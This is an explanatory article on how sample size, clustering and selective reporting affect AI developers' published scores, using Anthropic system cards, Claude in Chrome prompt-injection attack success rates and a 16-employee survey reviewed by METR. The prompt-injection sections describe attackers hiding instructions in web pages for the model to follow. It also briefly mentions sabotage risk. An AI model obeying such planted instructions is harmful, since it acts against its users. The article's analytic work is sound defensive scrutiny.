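# Signs of small samples and selective reporting in AI developers' published figures

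## How a published AI score is produced and how uncertain it is

Companies that build AI models test them before release and publish results such as the share of mathematics problems a model solved or the share of attacks that got past its defences. A figure that a developer publishes about its own model or product is called a self-reported figure. Such figures appear in launch posts, risk reports and system cards, which are documents issued with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Customers use these figures to compare products, and outsiders usually start from them when judging a model's risks. Some are based on thousands of questions, while others are based on thirty questions or a handful of people, or are the best of several results, the rest of which were never published. Readers cannot see these differences in the score itself, since 80% of 30 questions and 80% of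 3,000 are both printed as 80%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It has chapters on dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks, refusals, the model's conduct and its scores on dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and generally took rival models' figures from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards.

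Developers also revise these documents after publication. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction of one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic made a more important correction to the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described a change to one benchmark's grading that the published scores did not yet include.

### From test items to a printed percentage

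The Fable 5.1 card gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 91.33% on the June 2026 edition of ArXivMath, a benchmark that the group MathArena draws each month from the abstracts of new mathematics papers. The edition has 49 items, an item being one question or task in a test. Each item is a research-level problem with a single final answer, and automated and manual checks remove problems that are trivial or not self-contained. Anthropic gave the model the full test four times, at the highest reasoning effort and without tools. Each pass through the test is a run, so the four runs produced 196 answers, each graded right or wrong. Only 179 correct answers out of 196 would give a score of 91.33%. With tools the score was 93.88%, or 184 out of 196, a gain of five answers. Anthropic adds that the training data may overlap with the month the problems came from, and that it had not checked.

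A reader can work out the number of test items here, but published figures often leave out the information needed to do so, and the most basic omission is the number itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a hallucination rate, the frequency with which the model states false things as fact, from an internal test. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, that the system card did not give the number of test items. Without it, readers don't know how many items the percentage is based on.

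The number of runs behind a score varies even within a single card, and a launch chart that gives only a percentage doesn't show it. Anthropic averaged most scores over five runs, but ArXivMath over four, a set of physics problems over sixteen, and a test of command-line work over ten for one model and fifteen for the models compared with it.

Excluded items are harder to notice, because a percentage doesn't show whether any were left out. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild 200 existing programs, and hidden tests check the results. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 because the original programs scored below 0.9 on those tests, a sign that the tests were unreliable. Fable 5.1's 87.6% therefore describes 166 tasks. The card states how many tasks Anthropic excluded and why, so a reader can disagree with the choice.

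Grading rules can change a score more than any of these. The testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, many of which the model's safeguards caused it to refuse. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores, each correct under its own grading rule. The score was 93.18% when a second model answered the refused questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

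Finally, a developer may have tried variants that it did not publish. A score depends on the prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rule used in the test. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 at medium effort (63.6%) with Fable 5 at a much higher setting (64.9%), because the newer model's score peaks at medium and then falls. The card explains this and plots the other settings. OpenAI's launch post for Astra included a general disclaimer, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", and Forlini reported that on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 the score was 99.9% or 63% depending on the software around the model. Publishing the highest score from several variants or runs is known as best-of-N selection. It raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest of several noisy results is usually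 a lucky one.

### Two sources of chance

Even if a developer discloses everything, the score still depends partly on luck. Another 49 problems from the same month would have suited the model a little better or a little worse. A language model also picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next. Extra runs average out the luck in the answers, but not the luck in which problems were chosen.

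Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, built a statistical framework on this distinction. Miller, who works at Anthropic, argues that evaluations are experiments, and that the field has largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. Industry practice is to set the highest number in bold without asking whether chance could explain the lead. The framework treats the items in a test as a random draw from a vast imagined population of similar items. What matters is the skill, the average score over that whole population, and the printed score is only an estimate of it. With n items and K runs, the variance of the estimate, a measure of its spread, is

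variance = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is the model's long-run success rate on an item, Var(x) measures how much that rate differs between items, and E[σ²] is the average randomness of a single answer. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to certain, these two terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Four runs instead of one halve the variance. No number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it, and only more items will shrink the rest.

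For one run of a test with right-or-wrong items, the formula for the standard error simplifies to √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give. For 24 correct answers out of 30, p is 0.8 and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. It is computed so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of such intervals contain the true value. The test sizes below are for one year's two papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

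| Score | Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 7.3 points | 65.7% to 94.3% |
| 85% | 198 | 2.5 points | 80.0% to 90.0% |
| 75% | 500 | 1.9 points | 71.2% to 78.8% |

Precision is expensive, because the number of items sits under a square root: to halve the error a developer needs four times as many.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters when the number of test items is missing. Forlini found that on launch day OpenAI's post first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, and by the next day as 4.2% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, software and run. Whether chance could halve this rate depends on how many items were tested. At 4.2%, the standard error is 2.0 points on 100 items and 0.3 points on 5,000. A 2.2-point swing would therefore be unremarkable on 100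 items but would need an explanation other than chance on 5,000.

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) observes that when AI companies draw error bars on their charts at all, the bars nearly always extend one standard error each way, often without a label. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to assume that it almost certainly does. Readers can correct for this by doubling the bar by eye before comparing two models.

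### Related items and close comparisons

The envelope formula assumes that items are independent, but results on related items tend to be similar, which is called clustering. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems translated into ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in Thai. When Miller corrected for clustering in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text, it roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Repeated answers to the same question are also clustered. For Mythos 5.1 on ArXivMath, the formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points if all 196 answers count as independent and 4.0 if only the 49 problems do. The correct value is somewhere between the two.

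To judge which of two models is better, Miller recommends comparing their results question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. In Miller's example, which uses two invented models, Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points. But only Galleon's 2.5-point win, on a test of 5,000 questions, is larger than chance would readily produce, so counting wins would pick the wrong model.

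Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a true gap of 3 points between two models four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and so advises that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The example assumes that each model's question scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. This makes the variance of the difference 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, but Miller mistakenly prints 1/9. With 1/12, the answer is about 727 questions. But the example also leaves out the randomness of answers. If each model answers each question once, and answers are as noisy as in Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, the requirement rises to about 3,600. The advice is therefore lenient for single-run tests, and a 3-point lead on 30 or 198 questions is very weak evidence.

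### Tests with fewer than a few hundred items

Benchmarks are getting smaller because expert-written tasks are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual confidence interval fails on such tests. It relies on the Central Limit Theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few items, the approximation is poor, and the formula also has to estimate the spread from the same few results.

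The failure is clearest at extreme scores. If a model gets all 30 items right, p(1−p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, showing no uncertainty after only 30 answers. At 27 out of 30, the interval extends past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results, on a 20-question test of tool use and on a 15-question AIME paper. The interval also shrinks to a point for safety tests with no recorded failures. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

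To measure the problem away from the extremes, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each at four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in all, and counted how often an interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time, which means they missed 1.5 times as often as they should have. On smaller tests they missed more often still. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by resampling the observed answers many times, also contained the true accuracy less often than they should have.

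Two alternatives remained reliable. One is the Wilson score interval, a 1927 formula that pulls the centre of the range towards 50% when there are few data. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. For 24 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. It is no wider than the usual interval but sits lower, because the usual one doesn't extend far enough downwards. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 88.6% to 100%. In the 198-item and 500-item examples, its ends differ from the usual ones by less than a percentage point. The Wilson formula also fails with clustered items, where only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the promised rate at every size.

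Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody knows in advance how many items are enough for a given test, and that the better intervals take only a line of code and are no worse on large samples. For a reader of system cards, the shortfall at 100 items is modest. The formula is badly wrong on very short tests and on scores near 0% or 100%, and safety results are often close to one of those extremes.

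### Checking figures from the outside

Forensic metascience is a body of methods, used in other sciences, for checking without the raw data whether the statistics in a paper are consistent with one another (Heathers, *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience*, 2025). The checks range from adding up percentages to the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported mean is possible for the stated sample size (Motulsky, *Book Review*). In 2017, *Statistical heartburn* applied such tools to four papers on pizza eating from a Cornell laboratory and found impossible values without access to the original data. Software can run some checks on a far larger scale. In work published in 2016, a program named statcheck recomputed about 250,000 p-values, the standard measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. It found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers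 it covered (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026).

An inconsistency of this sort is a reason to ask for data. In Polytechnique Insights' *How to spot errors in medical research publications*, Heathers says the aim is to "modify trust by evaluating research consistency", and denies that the method exists to find fraud. Innocent explanations are common. Statcheck flags p-values that researchers have properly adjusted for multiple tests, and passes papers that omitted the adjustment, according to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016). Researchers may also withhold data to protect the people who took part in a study. Proof requires the underlying records, a repeat of the test or an admission. Asking for data can still be worthwhile. *Can I trust this paper?* describes how a journal editor, T. Miyakawa, requested the data behind 41 suspiciously neat manuscripts.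 The researchers withdrew 21 at once, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results. These outcomes do not show how many of the 40 contained invented numbers.

The Fable 5.1 card reports results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 command-line tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 attempts, and three other models had 990 attempts each. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for every model. The envelope formula gives 1.9 points for 660 attempts and 1.6 for 990 if every attempt counts as independent, but about 6 points if only the tasks do. On a sister benchmark with 70 tasks and a similar number of attempts, Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points and says most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks.

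The match is a sign that the smaller error ignores clustering. There may be an innocent explanation. The 66 tasks may be about equally hard for each model, in which case clustering adds little to the error, or Anthropic may have wanted to express only the noise between runs. The match does not cast doubt on the scores themselves, since the public leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 51.8%, close to the 52.3% Anthropic measured. It does make it less certain that Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 would hold on a new set of tasks. Readers could largely settle that question if they had the number of successes on each of the 66 tasks for both models.

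## Attack success rates for Claude in Chrome: inferring a sample size from a percentage

Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's models read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. Its main security problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. The launch post, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reports a test of 123 cases representing 29 attack scenarios. The attack success rate (the share of attacks that worked) fell from 23.6% to 11.2% after Anthropic added new safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison responded that 11.2% was "still a catastrophic failure rate".

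An attack success rate of 23.6% matches 29 successes out of 123. But no whole number of successes out of 123 gives 11.2%, since 13 gives 10.6% and 14 gives 11.4%.

### The GRIM test

This check is a version of the GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which relies on whole numbers adding up to a whole number. If ten people each give a whole-number rating from 1 to 5, the mean is a whole number divided by ten, so it can be 3.4 or 3.5 but not 3.47. Larger groups allow more values, but gaps remain between them.

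One worked example comes from CRAN's *GRIM*, a guide to software that runs the test. Suppose a paper reports a mean of 5.27 for 43 people. Before rounding, the mean was at least 5.265 and less than 5.275. Multiplying both ends by 43 gives a total between 226.395 and 226.825. There is no whole number in that range, so 43 whole-number answers cannot have a mean of 5.27. The nearest possible means are 5.26 and 5.28. In general, a mean M printed to D decimal places for N people passes if some whole number S satisfies

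(M − 0.5 × 10^−D) × N ≤ S < (M + 0.5 × 10^−D) × N

Brown and Heathers (2017) applied this to psychology in *The GRIM Test*. They took 260 recent articles from leading journals and could test 71. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine data sets. In all nine cases they confirmed at least one reporting error, and three articles needed extensive corrections. Researchers who share their data may differ from those who don't, so the nine may not be representative of the 36.

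The GRIM test loses power as samples grow. With means printed to two decimals, the range of possible totals is N/100 wide. At N = 100, it is one unit wide and always contains a whole number, so every mean passes, including wrong ones. For percentages printed to one decimal, this limit rises to 1,000, because 11.2% is 0.112, which has three decimals. Below the limit, the chance that a random figure fails is 1 − N/10^D, where D is the number of decimals in the figure when written as a proportion. With 123 attacks, 87.7% of all percentages printed to one decimal would fail.

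The test also raises false alarms when critics apply it to the wrong data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary from July, collects examples from journal debates and from PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Some critics tested participants' mean age as if everyone had given it in whole years, although researchers may have calculated it from dates of birth. In a dispute over whether men respond to the smell of women's sexual arousal, a critic assumed that each participant had given one rating per score, which made several means look impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, so the correct denominator was two or three times the number of participants. Some of the means were possible with that denominator.

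Other false alarms come from using the full sample when some answers are missing, or from misjudging the precision of a figure. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not, and authors sometimes drop the final zero. Some software also rounds a final 5 to the nearest even digit instead of always rounding up. The commentary therefore recommends conditional wording, such as "GRIM-inconsistent if the variable was integer-scored and N is correct".

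### Why 11.2% may still be correct

The test works well for attack success rates because each attack either succeeds or fails, so the rate is a mean of ones and zeros. With 123 attacks, a rate of 11.2% would require between 13.71 and 13.84 successes, and no whole number falls in that range. The figure is therefore impossible if Anthropic counted every case exactly once. Anthropic did not say in the post whether it did.

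Anthropic may have run the test several times and averaged the results. Two passes would require between 27.43 and 27.68 successes, and three would require between 41.14 and 41.51, but neither range contains a whole number. Four equal passes would fit, since 55 successes in 492 attempts make 11.18%, which rounds to 11.2%. But about half of all one-decimal percentages are possible with 492 attempts, so this fit is very weak evidence that Anthropic ran the test four times.

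Anthropic may instead have left out attacks that the model never encountered, for example because it did not open the page containing them. In that case 11.2% could be 10 successes out of 89, 11 out of 98, 12 out of 107 or 13 out of 116. It could also be 9 out of 80, which is exactly 11.25%, if the software rounded halves to the even digit. A denominator of 89 would fit both published rates, because 21 out of 89 is 23.6%. Averaging the success rates of the 29 scenarios without weighting them by number of cases could also give 11.2%.

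Anthropic's later practice makes the second explanation the most likely. In November 2025, Anthropic calculated success rates for the extension as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered. It did so because, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, models navigate the test environments differently and do not all encounter every attack. Neither the November publication nor the system card covers the August 2025 figures. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the number of attacks it included and the number that succeeded. The answer would matter little to Willison's objection, which applies equally to 10.6% and 11.4%.

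### A fall from 35.7% to 0%

Anthropic also tested its safeguards on a "challenge" set of four browser-specific attack types, where they reduced the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%. The post does not give the number of attacks, but a reader can run the GRIM arithmetic in reverse to find which totals could produce 35.7%. The smallest is 14 attacks, with 5 successes. The next is 28, with 10 successes, and below 115 only multiples of 14 work. If Anthropic tried each of the four attack types equally often, the total must also be divisible by 4, so it made at least 28 attempts.

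The real denominator may have been much larger than the smallest possible one, but a small minimum is still some evidence of a small test. Only 65 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0% to 100% fit any denominator of 14 or less, so a result from a large test would rarely fit such a small denominator by chance.

If the set was that small, the zero is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The zero-result bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

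(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 14 attempts, 0.05^(1/14) is 0.807, so the bound is 19%. If 19% of attacks succeeded in the long run, about one in twenty tests of 14 attempts would still record no successes. The bound is 10% for 28 attempts and close to 3/n for larger numbers of attempts, n.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the fall itself. If the safeguards made no difference, and there were 14 attempts before the change, 14 after it and five successes in all, all five would land in the first group only about 2% of the time. Even the smallest possible test is therefore fairly good evidence that the safeguards helped against these attacks, but it is poor evidence that the remaining rate was near zero. Anthropic had developed the mitigations with browser-specific attacks in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about attack types the company had not thought of.

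### 123 cases in 29 scenarios

Anthropic stated the denominator for the main test, but the 123 cases came from 29 scenarios, or about 4.2 cases each. Cases from the same scenario are clustered, so they provide less information than 123 unrelated attacks would. Miller advises developers to publish the number of clusters next to the number of questions, and Anthropic did so here. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* omitted this detail and described the test as one of "123 attack scenarios".

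Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per scenario and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same scenario. If r is 0, all 123 cases are independent. If r is 1, all cases in a scenario turn out the same way, and the test is equivalent to only 29 independent cases. With r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3.24 × 0.5 = 2.62, which leaves the equivalent of about 47 independent cases (123 / 2.62). The formula assumes scenarios of equal size, and unequal ones would usually reduce the number further.

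Anthropic did not publish r, but a later test gives some idea of it. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a browser test with 129 environments and ten attempts in each, or 1,290 attempts. Without safeguards, and with the model reasoning at length before acting, 3.70% of the attempts succeeded. That must mean 48 successes, although 48 out of 1,290 is 3.72%. Anthropic probably rounded the rate to 3.7% and then added a zero to match the other figures in the column.

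Those 48 successes all came from 11 of the 129 environments. If they had been scattered at random, about 41 environments would have had at least one. The counts of 48 and 11 imply that r was between 0.36 and 0.83. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, which attackers defeated in 81 environments, the lower limit is 0.19. So 0.5 is a reasonable but uncertain guess for the 2025 test.

Clustering weakens the evidence that the 12.4-point fall in the success rate was real. With 123 independent cases before and after, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points, and chance would rarely produce such a fall. With only 47 independent cases, the standard error is 7.7 points, and chance becomes a plausible explanation. A case-by-case comparison would be more precise, but Anthropic did not publish the results for each case.

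The baseline is also unclear. Anthropic described the 23.6% as the rate "without our safety mitigations" in the text of the post, but as the rate with "only previous safety mitigations" in the chart's caption.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a larger test, with each rate based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The safeguards from the original launch lowered the attack success rate from 13.8% to 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 8.0% to 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, much smaller reductions than in August, when the rate had halved. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the August test was smaller, but the attacks had also changed, and Anthropic had not said which model it tested in August. The attempts in the larger test were also clustered. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment, so 3,200 attempts could have come from as few as 32 environments.

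### The figures of August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic moved the extension from beta to general availability on its paid plans. Its release post, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, gives much lower figures. With the newest safeguards, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. The post does not give the number of attempts, but 0.3% implies at least 286, because one success in 285 would round to 0.4%. If Anthropic used all 1,290 attempts from the test in the Opus 5 card, four of them succeeded.

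Four successes against Fable 5 and none against Opus 5 are weak evidence that Fable 5 is easier to attack. If the two models were equally robust, all four successes would be against the same model one time in eight, and more often if the four came from the same environment.

The reported rates of zero are also uncertain. For no successes in 1,290 independent attempts, the upper bound is 0.23%. If all ten attempts in an environment always had the same outcome, there would be only 129 independent results and the bound would be 2.3%. The correct bound lies between the two and applies only to attacks like those in the test. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5's zero suggested that the model may have solved browser-based prompt injection. Anthropic had written in November 2025 that a success rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk", and the test could not rule out a rate that high if attempts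 in the same environment strongly tended to have the same outcome.

Between August 2025, when the attack success rate was 11.2%, and August 2026, when it was 0.3%, Anthropic replaced the test, the grader that decides whether an attack succeeded, and the model's thinking setting. The two rates therefore don't show that attacks became 37 times less likely to succeed. The results for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic tested repeatedly, show the effect of such changes. The rates below are shares of attempts, and the last column is for the safeguards available in November 2025.

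| Published | Test | Opus 4.5 alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 5.06% | 0.21% |
| August 2026 | stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% |

Success rates for the same model, with safeguards from the same month, differ by a factor of 80. Most of the difference is probably due to the attacks, though the grader and the thinking setting also changed. The rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In the February test, with extended thinking and no safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 6.40% of attempts but at least once in 18.77% of scenarios, and either number could appear as "the attack success rate".

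Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each validly measures its own quantity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would not fix that comparison or the one between 11.2% and 0.3%. Comparisons within a single test are safer. In the August 2026 test, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, both without safeguards.

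Readers can make these distinctions because Anthropic disclosed the changes. In the release post, it explained that it had retired the first test because attacks no longer succeeded, that the old grader was no longer available, and that it reported results with thinking on because Fable 5 cannot run without it. It also said that people had reviewed the successful attacks by hand. The Opus 5 card gives rates by attempt and by scenario. In the card, Anthropic also attributed a rise from 0.39% to 0.43% in another test to one extra success in 2,800 attempts and called the change indistinguishable from noise.

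Other developers gave outsiders less to check. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection. Anthropic had published results for four kinds of use, including browsing. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind, and Google had published no results.

*Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic's help page for customers, omits some of this detail. It gives the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 with current safeguards as "less than 0.08%". This matches a result in the Opus 5 card, where one attempt in 1,290 succeeded, or 0.078%. The help page's figure is therefore the measured rate, rounded up, though a customer would probably read it as an upper limit. After one success in 1,290 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.37% by the same 5% standard, and clustering would raise that limit.

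## Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

Some safety figures come from surveying people rather than testing a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it argued that the model could not yet do the job of a junior AI researcher. The main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own employees. The system card gives the result as 0 out of 16, but five of those employees had at first answered differently.

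The question came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. A model reaches one of the policy's thresholds, AI R&D-4, when it can do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. The concern is that such a model could speed up AI development so much that methods for assessing and reducing its risks fall behind.

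Anthropic had built automated research tasks to show that its models fell short of this threshold, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code. Opus 4.6 made the code 427 times faster when run with experimental scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. It concluded that the tasks no longer helped to rule out the threshold, and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". Anthropic's remaining evidence was the survey and general impressions of the model.

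The finding made little difference to the safeguards. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed to meet a security standard it already applied and write a case about the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals, which it chose to prepare anyway. But its February 2026 Risk Report also relied mainly on the survey for the broader claim that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

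### From five answers to none

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether there was a more than 50% chance that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. According to the card's chapter on the release decision, "None of the 16 internal survey participants believed" that the model could completely take over entry-level remote jobs in research or engineering, given current or near-future tools. The summary of the autonomy tests has "0 of 16 participants". Only the section on the survey gives the original answers. Eleven people said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

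Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported very small gains in their own productivity. According to the card, all five either had been judging an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

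One of the five never directly answered the question again, according to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR said it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

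The conflicting answers were a good reason to ask the five what they had meant. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. If each had a one-in-ten chance of having wrongly said "unlikely", the chance that at least one did is 69%. Following up on only one kind of answer can only move the count in one direction. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16.

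METR also worried that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

### What 16 answers can establish

The first answers and the final count support quite different estimates of staff opinion. The first answers, five out of 16, give 31%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 14% to 56%. For the final count of none out of 16, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 17%. Leaving out the person who didn't answer raises that bound only to 18%, but counting that person as a yes raises it to 26%.

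These ranges are calculated as if the 16 were a random sample of technical staff, but Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure jobs. Its earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of its models. Anthropic said that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but that people with little experience of a model are poorly placed to judge it. It wanted to include a wider range of staff in future surveys.

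Neither 31% nor 0% is the probability that the model meets the threshold. The survey's lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who all thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who all thought it was 1%.

The original answers are just as hard to turn into a probability. If "already possible" counts as certainty, the average estimate among the 16 could have been anywhere from 22% to 66%. After the follow-up, the average among the 15 who answered could have been anywhere from just above zero to just under 50%.

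A larger survey would have given a better estimate of how many employees held each opinion, but it would not have shown whether those opinions were right. All the respondents were judging the same model and may have shared blind spots.

Sample size matters more for the survey's other result, on productivity. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their output by between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 answered and one of them estimated 700%, the mean of the other 15 would be 115%. Anthropic noted that the estimates were more modest than in its earlier surveys of heavy users. Because the respondents were different, that comparison is weak evidence about the models.

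Anthropic also didn't set a pass mark for the replacement question in advance, so readers can't tell how many yes answers would have changed its decision. It expected a model at the threshold to receive many yes answers across most or all of its research areas, and five out of 16 might have fallen short of that too. Anthropic could therefore have included the original split in its summary and still defended its conclusion.

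### METR's ratings

METR raised nine issues across the two versions of its review. It rated an issue "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, and "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but, in METR's view, did not overturn that conclusion. METR did not use its third rating, "critical".

| Issue | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| Anthropic reported a missing answer as a no | Significant |
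| The lowest answer option covered everything below 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic did not argue why AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor |
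| The survey had only 16 responses | Minor |
| The risk report omitted that the assumed scaffolding improvements were "modest" | Minor |

METR rated the small sample a minor weakness, though it is the easiest one to spot from outside. The answer options were a bigger problem, because sixteen opinions that the chance is under 50% are not enough to support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people and describing how much access each respondent had had to the model, and for how long.

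METR doubted staff judgement because of its own randomised controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It was especially sceptical that people could estimate how much a model they had barely used might improve with better scaffolding.

The survey's wording may have made this worse. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that it was a main input to the decision on stricter safeguards. The label above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it acceptable to mention the purpose, but found it plausible that the framing nudged people towards understating the model's capabilities.

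Anthropic's question did not cover the case where AI runs all the experiments, writes all the code and analyses all the results while people choose the direction. Progress could then accelerate enormously without any model fully replacing a researcher, so even a perfectly run survey would have left a gap in the argument.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the key fields unaided, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating any of those fields. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on its use inside the company. This additional evidence makes the conclusion more credible, but the months of public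 use could not have informed the decision to release the model. In March, METR (2026) had relied partly on the same kind of evidence when it reviewed a separate report on the risk of Opus 4.6 committing sabotage.

METR worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information or veto publication. METR had the right to disclose any redactions, but Anthropic made none. A veto could lead to selective reporting, because readers would not see a review that the company had blocked. Anthropic allowed this review to be published even though it was critical, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

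METR wrote two versions of the review. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct the risk report to say that one respondent never directly answered, and will add the word "modest", so it omits the two corresponding issues. METR recommended that readers use the original.

### Later surveys and reviews

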